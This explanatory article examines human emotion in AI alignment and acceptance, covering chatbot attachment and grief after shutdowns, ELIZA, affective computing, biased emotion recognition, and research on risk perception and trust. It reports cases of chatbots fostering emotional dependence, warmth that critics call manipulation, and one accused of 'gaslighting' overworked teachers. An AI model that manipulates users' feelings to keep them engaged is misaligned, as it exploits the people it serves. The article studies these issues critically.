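# Human emotion in AI alignment research and in public acceptance of AI

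## What emotion, attachment, trust and alignment mean here

People have feelings about artificial intelligence (AI), and AI systems also affect how people feel. Some users grow fond of a chatbot, a program that converses in ordinary language, and mourn its loss. Other people fear AI or object to it on moral grounds. Researchers who work on alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend or value, disagree about how much these feelings should count. Developers and lawmakers have already had to respond to them.

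Cheng Yu runs a hotpot restaurant in Shandong, China, where she works until nearly one in the morning. She used to end the night by telling Ai Rui, a chatbot whose personality and voice users could choose, that she had finally finished. She regarded it as her lover. On 15 July 2026 at least two large Chinese platforms removed the human-like chatbots that their users had built. Cheng had just written to Ai Rui that she was on her way home to cook when she received an error notice that the chatbot no longer existed. Jiang (姜, 2026), in *我的AI恋人，消失在这个夏天* ("My AI lover disappeared this summer"), reports that a month later she was so absent-minded that she cut her hand while chopping and did not notice. At night she rereads the old chats until she falls asleep. Boles (2026), in *Chatbot attachment issues*, reports a study in which some users grieved after a much smaller change, an update to their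 companion's personality.

A case like this combines three questions. Does Cheng's grief show that she valued something that a system built to serve her should have taken into account? How had the affectionate messages affected her feelings? And how do feelings about AI, both hers and those of people alarmed by such a bond, influence which systems a society will accept?

The answers to these questions can differ. Her grief may be good evidence that she needed company at one in the morning, even if the chatbot also deepened that need. The Chinese rules that took effect on the day Ai Rui vanished forbid providers from inducing emotional dependence. A public that dislikes AI lovers might welcome the rules whether or not AI lovers do any harm.

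### Affect, emotion, mood and attachment

Affect is the broadest of these terms and covers any state that feels pleasant or unpleasant, calm or aroused. According to Rust (2026), in *Emotions, Moods, and Affective States*, researchers agree on rather little about such states beyond their valence, or how pleasant or unpleasant they are. Many add arousal, the degree of activation. Excitement and relaxation are both pleasant but differ in arousal, while distress is as aroused as excitement but unpleasant. Seeing an ordinary chair generally produces no affect.

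An emotion is an episode of affect about something, such as fear of losing a job or fondness for a chatbot. Moods typically lack an object and last longer. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Emotion* says emotions last seconds or minutes. But duration doesn't separate the two sharply. Rust notes that the American Psychological Association defines mood in one sense as a short-lived state and in another as a state that can last for weeks. For questions about AI, the object matters more than the duration, because a feeling about something can misrepresent it.

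The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emotion* (2018) distinguishes between fitting and warranted emotions. On the dominant view, fear presents its object as a danger and sadness presents it as a loss. An emotion is fitting when the object really has that property, and warranted when the evidence suggests that it does. If a swimmer panics at a realistic, remote-controlled replica of a shark, the fear is warranted but not fitting.

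Cheng's affection may be of that kind. Ai Rui wrote that it would always be behind her, and added in brackets that it was holding her hand. If affection presents its object as something that cares in return, she had plenty of evidence that Ai Rui did. But Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* that the behaviour of current systems is not conscious or driven by emotion in the way that human relationships are. Her sadness is harder to dismiss, because she did lose a nightly conversation and the one place where she mentioned her cracked, work-worn hands. The same user can therefore have one feeling about a chatbot that doesn't fit the facts and another that does, which is a reason to distrust any blanket verdict on emotions about AI.

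Emotional attachment is a lasting bond with a particular system whose loss would distress the person. Psychologists have a stricter test for attachment, and they dispute whether bonds with chatbots pass it. Kirk and colleagues take three features from the psychology of human relationships: each party's behaviour affects the other, neither party is replaceable, and past exchanges shape later ones. They argue that only the user's perception of these features counts, whatever happens inside the machine. Some of the users in Jiang's report exported more than a million characters of chat and loaded them into programs on their own computers, hoping to keep their partners alive. Cheng, who did not try, was among those who thought that a copy with the same data and memories would no longer be the same.

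Emotional dependence is reliance on a system for comfort or support that the person finds hard to reduce, or that displaces other support. A person can be attached without being dependent. Cheng was plainly attached, but to judge whether she was dependent we would need to know other facts, such as whether she had tried to cut down and whether the chats had replaced friends.

Nobody can observe these states directly, so researchers mostly ask people how they feel, for instance on a scale from 1 to 5. Rust notes that facial expressions and skin responses often don't match the answers. Unlike answers on a memory test, answers about how upset someone is can't be checked against a correct one, and every survey of feelings about AI has this problem.

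### What feelings do

According to emotion theory, feelings move people to act and direct their attention to what matters. In *Affective AI Safety*, Ifländer, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues (2026) call the first role conative and the second epistemic.

The link between emotion and action is clearest in fear. According to one prominent theory, described in an entry on emotion in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, an emotion is a readiness to act towards some goal. On this theory, fear is a readiness to avoid something for protection, and its urgency interrupts whatever else the person is doing. The theory has trouble explaining joy at winning a race, which need not aim at anything further, and grief, which tends to make people do less. Feelings usually change what people are motivated to do, even if the theory doesn't fit every emotion.

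Emotions direct attention. A hiker who meets a bear focuses on it without first working out which facts about the forest to ignore. The philosopher Ronald de Sousa argued that directing attention in this way is a large part of what emotions are for. A reasoner who had to check every fact for relevance would never reach a decision, and emotions shorten the list by making a few features stand out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes how this can mislead people. People in love notice none of the beloved's faults, and so can miss massive evidence of deceit.

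Someone fond of a chatbot may likewise fail to notice that it flatters her. Ifländer and colleagues argue that if a system gradually reshapes a person's feelings, it also changes what she wants and notices, which makes it hard for her to see that anything has changed. This is an inference from what emotions do. Researchers would have to follow actual users over time to learn how often it happens.

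For most of the history of Western philosophy, the usual view was that emotion distorts reasoning. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science traces this view back to Plato and Aristotle, who thought that people must control or educate their emotions to avoid acting against their better judgement. The Stoics went further and held that most emotions are mistaken judgements about what is important. Seneca wanted anger destroyed rather than merely controlled. Kant thought that a person who acts from emotion lacks autonomy. David Hume, the notable dissenter, held that reason cannot motivate people by itself and can only find ways to satisfy their passions.

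Most contemporary theorists are closer to the view that reasoning depends on emotion. The neuroscientist Antonio Damasio gave this view its best-known scientific defence, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises. He proposed that feelings simplify choices by quickly marking options as good or bad. He pointed to patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the front of the brain. These patients dithered at length over the date of their next doctor's appointment and took irrational risks when gambling.

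Researchers still dispute whether the evidence supports Damasio's hypothesis. Even if it does, the hypothesis implies only that people decide badly without the right emotional signals, not that every emotion helps. The same encyclopedia describes a man in a burning house who panics, ignores the fireman's directions and runs for the closest door, forgetting that there is no way out through it. The modern view gives people a reason to consider their feelings but leaves open how far to believe them in a particular case.

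### Alignment and its moving target

Most current chatbots run on a language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to continue a piece of writing. Developers commonly refine these models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains them to produce answers that human raters prefer.

Kirk and colleagues cite a standard definition of alignment as building values into an AI system so that it reliably acts as it should, which includes following the instructions, intentions or preferences of its developers and users. Even one person's instructions, intentions and preferences can conflict. At one in the morning, Cheng preferred comfort, and Ai Rui provided it. But Cheng also wondered, very occasionally, how anyone could hold hands as rough as hers. If that was a wish for human company, a system might satisfy her preference for comfort every night for years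 without helping to fulfill that wish.

A deeper difficulty is that human preferences can change, sometimes because of the AI system itself. Alignment researchers have traditionally assumed, to keep the problem tractable, that human goals are stable, defined in advance and independent of the system. According to Kirk and colleagues, human preferences have none of these properties. A user might come to prefer a chatbot's company because she has spent months talking to it. The system has then helped shape her feelings and preferences, so her satisfaction is weaker evidence that it was aligned with what she valued to begin with.

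Some researchers have proposed including affect in the machine's objective. Aliman and Kester (2019), in *Requisite Variety in Ethical Utility Functions for AI Value Alignment*, start from the premise that an AI can avoid violating people's ethical intuitions only if it contains a model of those intuitions. A classical utilitarian function, U(s′), scores only the state of the world that results from an action. Human moral judgement also depends on who acted, what they did and the judge's own condition, and on their reading of the neuroscience, affect is part of every such judgement. They therefore propose a function Uₓ(s, a, s′), which gives the value that a particular observer x assigns to the transition from state s to state s′ through action a. Affect enters through the observer's mental state. A function that omits it may misjudge cases in which people's verdicts depend on feeling, and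 an attacker can search for those cases.

This argument is persuasive about prediction, at least if the neuroscience is right (it belongs to one of several rival schools). A model that omits one of the causes of human judgement will make mistakes in predicting it. But it doesn't follow that an AI should share the judgements it learns to predict. Disgust at harmless strangers also shapes moral judgements, and few people would want it included in an AI's objective.

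### Acceptance and trust

Acceptance means being willing to use an AI system or to have it used in society. A person can accept AI in one sense but not the other. For example, someone might use a chatbot at work and still vote to restrict it.

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on how people work with machines, defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Trust differs from reliance, which is behaviour. Calibrated trust matches the system's capabilities, overtrust exceeds them, and distrust falls short of them.

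Their examples show both errors. When the automated navigation of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. In some paper mills, operators undermined the potential benefits of automated controllers by rejecting them.

Acceptance is easily misplaced because people accept things for reasons unrelated to reliability. Lee and See cite experiments on software with a personality, in which dominant users tend to like a program that tells them "You should definitely do this", while submissive users tend to prefer "Perhaps you should do this". The wording makes the advice more welcome but no more accurate. Circumstances also affect use. An operator may trust a machine but have no time to switch it on, and an office worker may have to use one they distrust. Usage figures combine all these influences.

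Affection for a system is also a poor test of its safety. In February 2026 the American company OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, a language model known for its warmth. *OpenAI Retires GPT-4o and Users Are Mourning Its 'Death'* (Small, 2026) reports that more than 21,000 people signed a petition to save the model, and that several wrongful-death lawsuits against the company mentioned it. Users spoke of the model's personality, which safety experts called manipulation. The petition is strong evidence that people liked the model, but not evidence of how it answered somebody in a crisis. The lawsuits do not establish that either, since they are allegations. Similarly, public fear or rejection of a system does not show that it is dangerous.

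Trust can also be justified in one respect and misplaced in another. Cheng could count on Ai Rui to answer after closing time, and its four or five steps for looking after her hands may have been good advice, but she could not count on the company to keep it running. Jiang writes that she knew the shutdown date but had never seriously thought about the parting.

### What the two sides claim

Advocates of considering emotion in alignment research say that neglecting it leaves harms undetected. Ifländer and colleagues argue that emotional harm often builds up over weeks or months of conversation in which no single message is objectionable. Developers' tests and RLHF raters mostly examine single messages. Ifländer and colleagues also cite a review of 144 open datasets for safety testing, the vast majority of which cover dangerous, toxic, biased or privacy-invading content, with little coverage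 of emotional harm. This is good evidence of a gap in measurement, but it doesn't show how much harm goes unmeasured.

One worry on the other side is that more attention to feelings gives developers a better tool for manipulating users. A system that can tell when its user is lonely can use that ability to comfort her, but also to keep her talking. Kirk and colleagues quote a blogger who unintentionally fell in love with a chatbot and wrote that he had never thought he "could be so easily emotionally hijacked".

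Another worry is paternalism. Ifländer and colleagues count an effect on someone's emotional life as a harm "whether or not recognized as harmful by the individual". A person whose feelings have changed gradually may be the last to notice, but this approach also lets outsiders overrule her. Many of the Chinese users who protested in the summer of 2026 insisted that they had no emotional dependence on their chatbots and were defending their digital intellectual property. Jiang suspects them of avoiding the word "love", and may be right. But if a user's denial does not count against the claim that a chatbot has harmed her, those who make the claim should explain what would count against it.

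Ifländer and colleagues criticize the International AI Safety Report of 2025 for concentrating on misuse, misinformation and the risks of growing capabilities, and for treating emotional harm as peripheral. A defender of the report could reply that this is the right order of priority, because attention to emotional harm distracts from graver dangers. Settling the disagreement requires knowing how common and severe the emotional harms are, and most of the measurements that could show that are ones that Ifländer and colleagues say the field still lacks.

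## Machines that evoke or read feelings, 1966–2019

Users were confiding in chatbots sixty years before Ai Rui disappeared. In 1966, Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), published a description of his program ELIZA. A user typed a sentence on a typewriter connected to a large shared computer, and the program typed a reply. In its best-known form, ELIZA imitated a Rogerian psychotherapist, who lets patients do most of the talking and often turns their own words into questions.

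### How ELIZA produced its replies

Weizenbaum (1966), in *ELIZA*, compared the program's method to that of a foreigner with a good ear who hears "I am very unhappy these days" but understands only the words "I am". He can still seem sympathetic by asking "How long have you been very unhappy these days?" He needs only a template that separates the words he knows from the rest, and a stock phrase to put the rest into.

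ELIZA scanned each sentence for keywords and swapped the first and second person. Each keyword had patterns for dividing the sentence, and each pattern had several reply templates. If a user types "I am lonely at night", the keyword is "I", and the swap produces "you are lonely at night". In the script that Weizenbaum printed with his paper, this fits the pattern (0 YOU ARE 0), where each 0 stands for any number of words. The fourth piece, "lonely at night", replaces the 4 in the first template, (IS IT BECAUSE YOU ARE 4 THAT YOU CAME TO ME), and the program types "Is it because you are lonely at night that you came to me". The question sounds concerned, but the program would ask it in the same form if the user wrote "purple" instead of "lonely".

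If a user typed "My sister never calls me", the words "my" and "sister" triggered ELIZA's reply, "Tell me more about your family". The program also stored some sentences containing "my". When a later sentence had no keyword, ELIZA could reply "Earlier you said your sister never calls you", which the user might easily take as a sign that somebody had been listening.

Weizenbaum ranked the keyword "everybody" above "I" because he thought that people who say "everybody" usually have someone particular in mind. ELIZA could therefore answer "I know everybody laughed at me" with "Who in particular are you thinking of". But most of the apparent understanding came from the user. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the psychiatrist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes that the psychiatrist has a reason for asking, not that he knows nothing about boats. ELIZA's users made the same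 assumption about the program.

### How users reacted

Weizenbaum reported that some users were "very hard to convince" that ELIZA was not human. The more famous story is about his secretary, who had watched him work on ELIZA for months and knew it was a program. After typing a few sentences to it, she asked him to leave the room.

The Eliza Archaeology project's *Weizenbaum's Secretary* (2024) compares Weizenbaum's 1967 and 1976 accounts of this story, which agree on the main points. The project casts more doubt on the sample conversation in the 1966 paper, in which a young woman complains about her boyfriend. Archived drafts show that Weizenbaum tidied up her lines, and he may have assembled them from several conversations. Nobody has established who she was. The evidence about ELIZA's users therefore consists mostly of anecdotes told by the program's author. The secretary may also have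 made her request simply because she did not want her employer to watch her type about her private life.

*The Limits of Computation*, an article on ELIZA by David Berry, quotes Weizenbaum's recollection that people quickly became emotionally involved with the program and "unequivocally" anthropomorphized it. *Joseph Weizenbaum*, a set of lecture notes from the University of St Andrews, reports that he was also shocked when therapists suggested using automated therapy programs.

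### Weizenbaum's case for keeping some roles human

In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Weizenbaum argued that computers should not do certain jobs even if they can. In a passage that *The Limits of Computation* quotes, he allowed that computers can make psychiatric and judicial decisions and may sometimes get them right, but "always and necessarily on bases no human being should be willing to accept". A computer does not grow up among people, so he thought its intelligence, however great, would always be alien to some human concerns.

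John McCarthy, a founder of AI research, reviewed the book harshly. He saw no objection to psychotherapy by machine if it cured people. Weizenbaum (1976), in *A Response to John McCarthy*, answered that prefrontal lobotomy, an operation on the front of the brain, also "cures" certain disorders, and that one must ask what harm a cure does. He feared that therapy by machine would change how patients see themselves. Surgeons must keep a psychological distance to cut into living flesh, and he thought that many of them end up seeing everyone, including themselves, as objects. A patient treated by a machine might learn to see herself the same way.

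Weizenbaum feared this would happen to patients, but he had not shown that it did. There is a little evidence for his prediction. When the sociologist Sherry Turkle arrived at MIT in 1975, she noticed that people talked of "debugging" their problems and clearing their mental "buffer", as The New Republic's *How Computers Reprogrammed Our Inner Lives* recounts. But people can use such metaphors without believing they are machines, as when they talk of letting off steam. Weizenbaum's reply also has little to offer patients who have no alternative to the machine because they cannot get a human therapist.

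### Politeness to a computer

Experiments can test whether ordinary users respond socially to machines. Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass, communication researchers at Stanford University, argued in *The Media Equation* (1996) that people apply to computers many of the social rules they apply to each other. One such rule is politeness. People tend to judge a teacher more kindly when the teacher is the one asking.

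Nass, Youngme Moon and Paul Carney tested this rule in *Are People Polite to Computers?* (1999). Thirty participants worked on a task with a text-based computer and then rated its performance on the same computer, on another, identical one or on paper. Those who answered on the same computer rated it more favourably than the other two groups did. A second study, with thirty more people and computers that spoke, had the same result.

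The groups were small, and the ratings do not show that anybody felt affection for the machine. Participants may just have been polite out of habit. Still, the computer in the first study had no face, voice or sympathetic manner, so people seem to need very little prompting to treat a machine socially. The result is also a reason to be careful with user ratings that a chatbot collects about itself.

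### Picard's case for machines that respond to emotion

Rosalind Picard, an engineer at MIT, saw promise in findings like these. Her book *Affective Computing* (1997) gave its name to the field that studies how computers can recognise, express and influence emotion. If people treat computers socially, a program that stays cheerful while its user grows furious will seem rude to them. Picard also cited Damasio's patients as evidence that emotion is part of intelligence. In one of her examples, a good piano teacher notices whether a pupil is bored or frustrated and adjusts the lesson. A computer tutor without that information will teach worse.

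Picard also discussed the dangers, including invasion of privacy and manipulation. In an experiment reported in *This Computer Responds to User Frustration* (2002), she, Jonathan Klein and Youngme Moon frustrated people with a faulty computer game and then gave them one of three text programs. One ignored their feelings, another let them report their complaints, and the third asked how they felt and responded with sympathy. People who received sympathy then played the game for significantly longer. The researchers took this as evidence that a computer can undo some of the bad feeling it causes. But a company with a faulty product could use the same technique to keep its customers from leaving.

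Sympathetic replies can also fail to address the cause of a user's distress. *Improved Emotional Alignment of AI and Humans* (Lomas, Bandyopadhyay and colleagues, 2024) describes a mental health chatbot that Singapore's government launched in 2022, partly for overworked teachers. Users complained of generic replies, and one accused it of trying to "gaslight" teachers into thinking their workload was normal. Lomas and colleagues conclude that such systems may need more emotional expertise. They may be right, but even that expertise would not have reduced the teachers' workload.

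Timothy Bickmore and Picard extended the idea from a single conversation to a relationship. *Establishing and Maintaining Long-Term Human-Computer Relationships* (2005) reports an experiment in which 101 people were asked to use an exercise program daily for a month. Some had an animated adviser that made small talk and expressed empathy. Others had an equivalent adviser without these social skills. After four weeks, users of the sociable adviser liked, respected and trusted it more, and were more eager to continue with it.

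The two advisers had the same job but differed in manner, so the extra trust did not come from better advice about exercise, which is a warning sign by the standard of calibrated trust. Bickmore and Picard could answer that doctors are right to learn a bedside manner because patients are more likely to follow sound advice when they trust it, but that defense applies only while the advice is sound.

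### Turkle's objection and the comfort of users

Turkle thinks that warmth from a machine misleads people. She touched on the problem in 1984, when she described children on a beach arguing about whether Merlin, an electronic toy that played tic-tac-toe, had cheated. Six-year-old Jenny decided that it could not have, because "Knowing is part of cheating." Turkle applies the same test to care when she objects to artificial companions. She argues that a machine cannot care about its user because nobody inside it knows or minds what happens to them.

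She has become more insistent as chatbots have improved. In *My chatbot is my boyfriend. What's the harm?* (2026), a Harvard Gazette interview about her book *Artificial Intimacy*, she calls first-person speech "the original sin of chatbots" and says that after the best of conversations the chatbot "doesn't care if you cook pasta or kill yourself". Infobae's *Nuestra humanidad corre peligro* (2026) reports that she has also suggested banning first-person speech by chatbots.

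It is unclear who is being misled. Some children are, if the parents in Kitson's *Chatbots blurring lines between humans and software, researchers warn* (2026) are right that their children believe there is a person inside the phone. Most adults know there is not. Turkle said in Harvard Gazette's *Lifting a few with my chatbot* (2024) that many people find pretend empathy fairly satisfying even though they realise it is not authentic. When her research associate had ChatGPT play her dead mother, Turkle found the words sentimental and clichéd and knew that nobody was there, but she kept asking it intimate questions.

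Her objection therefore needs to rest on more than false belief, and she also argues that people who get used to a companion that never judges or disappoints them will become dissatisfied with their friends and families. That would harm even a user with no false beliefs about the machine. She does not object to every conversation with a machine, though. In *AI Chatbots Pose Unique Dangers for Young People* (McDiarmid, 2026), she says that no attachment to an AI companion is healthy for a child or teenager, but she also describes coming home from a Chekhov play at eleven at night and discussing it with ChatGPT. She had told it not to use the first person, and she did not feel at risk.

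The reply to Turkle is that the comfort is real even if the empathy is not. Julian De Freitas, who studies chatbots at Harvard Business School, says in Harvard Gazette's *When lonely hearts turn to AI* (2026) that people temporarily feel less lonely after talking to a caring chatbot. Sad songs also give listeners real consolation without caring about them. In the same discussion, the psychologist Anat Perry says that a good friend does more than comfort you, and sometimes tells you to get out of bed, or that you were in the wrong and should apologise.

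When the Gazette asked Turkle about users who report being happier and less lonely, she answered that people can offer each other something "wonderful and sustaining", and that families and politics need their attention. She may well be right, but this does not show that the users are mistaken about feeling better. What the chatbot replaces matters more. A user loses little by spending an hour with it if she would otherwise have been alone, as Cheng probably would have been at one in the morning, and much more if she would have been with a friend. Researchers have since begun to follow users over time to find out which kind of time the chatbot replaces.

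### Reading a feeling from a face or voice

Picard's programme also required machines to detect emotions, which is a different problem from evoking them. Facial software usually finds the face in an image, marks points such as the eyebrows and the corners of the mouth, and measures their positions or movements. Newer systems instead learn useful features directly from the image. A classifier, a program trained on many labelled examples, then scores the face for each of a few emotions, such as anger or sadness. The product reports the highest-scoring one as the person's emotion. Voice systems do much the same with pitch, loudness, speed and pauses.

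The weak point of classifiers that read emotion from faces is their training labels. In many image collections, actors posed the emotions or raters chose a word for each face. The classifier therefore learns which emotion people would say a face shows. Inferring what the person feels from that label requires assuming that each emotion has its own recognisable expression.

Lisa Feldman Barrett and four colleagues examined this assumption in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (2019), a review of more than a thousand studies. They found that people smile when happy and scowl when angry more often than chance would predict. But on average people scowl less than a third of the time when they are angry, and they also scowl when concentrating or confused. Expressions vary across cultures and situations, and between people in the same situation.

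Suppose that a camera records an employee at 1,000 moments. She is angry in 100 of them and scowls in 30 of those. In the other 900 she scowls 90 times, because she is thinking hard or the sun is in her eyes. Software that treats every scowl as anger will be wrong about 90 of her 120 scowls and will miss 70 of her 100 angry moments.

In *Sixteen Facial Expressions Occur in Similar Contexts Worldwide* (2021), Alan Cowen and colleagues used machine learning to analyse six million videos from 144 countries. They found that certain expressions occurred in similar contexts across the world, such as a look of triumph at sporting events. This counts against the view that expressions are merely local conventions. It does less to support emotion recognition, because the researchers did not ask the people in the videos what they felt, and an employer or a school wants to know what one person feels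 at one moment.

### Bias by race and sex

Such errors affect some people more than others. For *Racial Influence on Automated Perceptions of Emotions* (2018), Lauren Rhue ran photographs of about 400 professional basketball players through two commercial systems. Face++ rated Black players as angrier than white players even when their smiles were similar. Microsoft's system rated them as more contemptuous when their expressions were ambiguous.

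Systems that read text show related biases. In *Examining Gender and Race Bias in Two Hundred Sentiment Analysis Systems* (2018), Svetlana Kiritchenko and Saif Mohammad tested 219 systems on sentences that differed only in the person they mentioned, such as "this man feels angry" and "this woman feels angry". More than three quarters of the systems tended to give higher scores to sentences about one sex or one race. The differences were mostly slight, but they would recur across the thousands of messages an employer might screen.

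The problem persists in language models. In *Angry Men, Sad Women* (2024), Flor Miriam Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues asked five models to take the part of a man or a woman and name the emotion they would feel in response to an event, such as a serious argument with someone dear. All five followed stereotypes, attributing anger more often to men and sadness more often to women. Because the events were the same for both, the models had no evidence about the individual to justify the difference.

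Ifländer and colleagues attribute many failures in emotion recognition to the categories used to label emotions. Most datasets use short lists of basic emotions derived from the work of the psychologists Paul Ekman and Robert Plutchik. These lists count frustration as anger and leave out what the emotion is about. A pupil frustrated with an equation and a pupil furious with the teacher can therefore receive the same label, though the teacher should respond to them differently.

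Health services, schools, personnel departments and security agencies use this software, although the European Union has since restricted some of these uses. Ifländer and colleagues expect people to start censoring what they express if a system keeps misreading their emotions. That seems plausible for an employee who knows a camera is scoring her face, and it would make the scores still harder to interpret.

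## Feelings in research on risk and trust, from 1978

While Weizenbaum was arguing about which jobs computers should do, psychologists in Oregon were studying why people accept some dangerous technologies and object to others. They found that people judge such technologies partly by how they feel about them. Engineers who studied autopilots and factory controls later concluded that trust in machines also depends partly on feeling.

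### How people rate hazards

In 1969 the engineer Chauncey Starr proposed a way to decide how safe a technology needs to be. He assumed that society had found, by trial and error, a nearly optimal balance between the risks and benefits of each activity. Economic data on existing activities should then reveal which trade-offs people accept. But people may also put up with a danger because they have no choice, or because nobody told them about it.

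In *How safe is safe enough?*, Fischhoff, Slovic, Lichtenstein and colleagues (1978) asked 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, to rate the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies. The participants also rated the level of risk they would find acceptable for each. They generally thought current risks were too high, which is hard to reconcile with Starr's optimum.

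Participants also rated each hazard on nine characteristics, such as whether people face it voluntarily, how new it is and whether it kills people one at a time or in large numbers. Many of these ratings rose and fell together, so the researchers used factor analysis, a statistical method that replaces correlated ratings with a few underlying dimensions. In later studies with more hazards, Slovic and his colleagues named the two main dimensions dread risk and unknown risk.

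A hazard scores high on dread risk if people dread it and see it as uncontrollable, catastrophic, fatal, involuntary or unfair to those who bear it. It scores high on unknown risk if it is new, invisible, slow to show its effects and poorly understood. Nuclear reactor accidents scored high on both, and bicycles scored low on both. Microwave ovens scored high on unknown risk but low on dread. By these criteria, a program that ranks hospital patients without their knowledge would probably score higher on dread than a chatbot that people choose to install.

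*Rating the risks* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1979) compared the League members with 15 professional risk assessors. The League members ranked nuclear power the riskiest of the 30 items, while the experts ranked it twentieth. The experts ranked X-rays seventh, while the League members ranked them twenty-second. The experts' ratings closely followed estimates of how many people each hazard kills in a year.

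Ignorance of the death toll explains only part of the gap. League members estimated that nuclear power kills fewer people in an average year than anything else on the list. But they expected far more deaths in a disastrous year and disliked other things about nuclear power, such as their lack of control over it. They and the experts partly meant different things by "risk".

### The affect heuristic

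People also tend to think that the riskier something is, the less benefit it has. They rate vaccines and antibiotics as very beneficial and fairly safe, and smoking as dangerous and of little benefit. In reality, risk and benefit probably rise together, because societies tend to ban things that are dangerous and useless. The pattern in people's judgments is not universal, since *How safe is safe enough?* reports little systematic relationship between perceived risk and perceived benefit.

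Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000), in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, attributed the pattern to feeling. They proposed that people who like a technology judge its risk to be low and its benefit high, while people who dislike it do the opposite, and they called this shortcut the affect heuristic. A rival explanation was that people asked about risk might subtract the benefits and report a net figure, without consulting their feelings.

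To tell the two explanations apart, the researchers put some participants under time pressure. Deliberate subtraction takes time, so the pressure should weaken the pattern if subtraction produced it and strengthen it if feelings did. Fifty-four psychology students in Western Australia rated the risks and benefits of 23 items, such as cars and chemical plants, on seven-point scales. Twenty-eight had 5.2 seconds to answer each question, and the rest had no time limit.

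For each item, the researchers correlated the students' ratings of its risk with their ratings of its benefit. A correlation of −1 would mean a perfect inverse relationship and 0 would mean none. The average was −0.37 under time pressure and −0.12 without it. For chemical plants, the figures were −0.62 and −0.10. The researchers also calculated a correlation for each student across 21 of the items, leaving out cigarettes and solar power, whose extreme ratings might have driven the result. These averaged −0.45 under time pressure and −0.33 without it, a difference that only approached statistical significance. The time pressure was mild, with the hurried students taking about 4.4 seconds per item and the others about 5.5.

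In a second experiment, the researchers gave students at the University of Oregon information about either risk or benefit to see whether it changed their judgement of the other. (The paper gives the number of students as 213 in one place and 219 in another.) Students rated nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives on ten-point scales, read a short text about each and rated them again. One text described nuclear power's good safety record and close federal supervision but did not mention its benefits. The average rating of its risk fell from 7.48 to 6.61, and the average rating of its benefit rose from 5.25 to 6.02. Ratings of the quality the text did not mention moved in the predicted direction in ten of the twelve combinations of text and technology.

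Individual students were less consistent. A text changed the judgement it was meant to change in only half of the 657 trials. In those trials, the other judgement moved as predicted in 45 per cent of cases, stayed the same in 31 per cent and moved the opposite way to the prediction in 23 per cent. The affect heuristic therefore describes an average tendency and would poorly predict what any one person will think.

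Neither experiment measured feelings directly. Finucane and colleagues inferred them from the ratings of risk and benefit. The second experiment leaves some room for the rival explanation. A student who was asked how beneficial nuclear power is "to US society as a whole" could reasonably subtract the harm it does, in which case good news about safety should raise the benefit rating. The time-pressure experiment counts against this explanation, but it was small. Together the experiments make the affect heuristic plausible but do not show how much of the pattern it explains.

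*Affect, Risk, and Decision Making* (Slovic, Peters and colleagues, 2005) later drew a wider distinction between risk as feelings, which is people's fast, intuitive reaction to danger, and risk as analysis, which uses logic and scientific deliberation.

### An illustration with a medical program

The heuristic might affect judgements about AI, as in this invented case. A hospital uses a program to look for tumours on scans. The program misses 5 in every 100 tumours and cuts the wait for a result from three weeks to three days.

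Some patients read only about the shorter wait. If they rely on the affect heuristic, the good news makes them like the program and think it misses fewer tumours, even though they have learned nothing that should change their estimate of that risk. Other patients read only about a woman whose tumour the program missed. They come to dislike the program and doubt that it saves much time, although her story had nothing to do with waiting. The two groups now disagree about the program's accuracy and its speed, and neither has received evidence on both.

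A change in the second judgement isn't always a mistake. If the woman's story made patients doubt how many tumours the program finds, that would be sound reasoning, because the more tumours it misses, the fewer it finds. The same reasoning doesn't apply to waiting time, which doesn't depend on how many tumours the program misses.

The hospital could exploit the heuristic by printing a leaflet about speed alone. More patients might then accept the program while knowing no more about its errors. A leaflet that also gave the error rate would give them something to check their feelings against, though hurried patients might still rely on those feelings.

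### Whether dread is a mistake

Some experts regard the public's dread of certain technologies as an error. They argue that people fear nuclear power because they don't know the technical facts or because news coverage focuses on accidents, and that such fears can lead to deaths. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many Americans drove long distances because they were afraid to fly. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer estimated that this caused about 1,500 additional road deaths over the following year. The affect heuristic gives some support to this view, because it implies that disliking one feature of a technology can distort beliefs about its other features.

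Slovic argued in 1987 that lay people sometimes lack information but have a richer idea of risk than experts do. If mountaineering and a chemical plant each kill ten people a year, an expert who counts expected deaths will rank them as equally risky. But the mountaineers chose the danger and enjoy the climb, while the plant's neighbours never agreed to the risk and most of the profits go elsewhere. A neighbour can accept the expert's count and still object more to the plant, because the count leaves out consent and the unfair division of harm and profit.

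The expected number of deaths also doesn't show how the deaths would occur. A plant that kills ten people every year and a plant with a 1 per cent annual chance of killing a thousand have the same expected toll. But the second could destroy a whole town, and it is reasonable to want to avoid that even at some cost.

The dread score cannot show which reading is right, because it combines a gut reaction with judgements about control, consent and fairness. Researchers would learn more by changing one of these and measuring dread again. If patients dread a diagnostic program less once they can refuse it, the lack of consent was part of what troubled them. The case for calling their dread an error is stronger if they dread the program just as much after being offered a choice and seeing its error rate.

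The same person can be right about one part of a risk and wrong about another. A patient may be right that the hospital should have asked her permission before using a program, and wrong about how often the program fails. Correcting her figures would not answer her complaint about consent. Early alignment writers mostly used this psychological research as a list of biases, but some of the later moral opposition to AI is about consent and fairness rather than the number of casualties.

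### Three routes to trust in a machine

Much of this research on risk concerned technologies that other people operate. Someone who works with an automated system also has to decide, sometimes from minute to minute, whether to rely on it. In their 2004 review, Lee and See describe three kinds of information people can base this decision on: how well the system has performed, how it works, and what its designers built it to do. People can process this information analytically, by analogy, or through their feelings.

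The analytic route is reasoning from evidence. A radiologist might compare a program's past answers with biopsy results and calculate how often it was right. This is slow, and few people have the time or the data to do it for every system they use.

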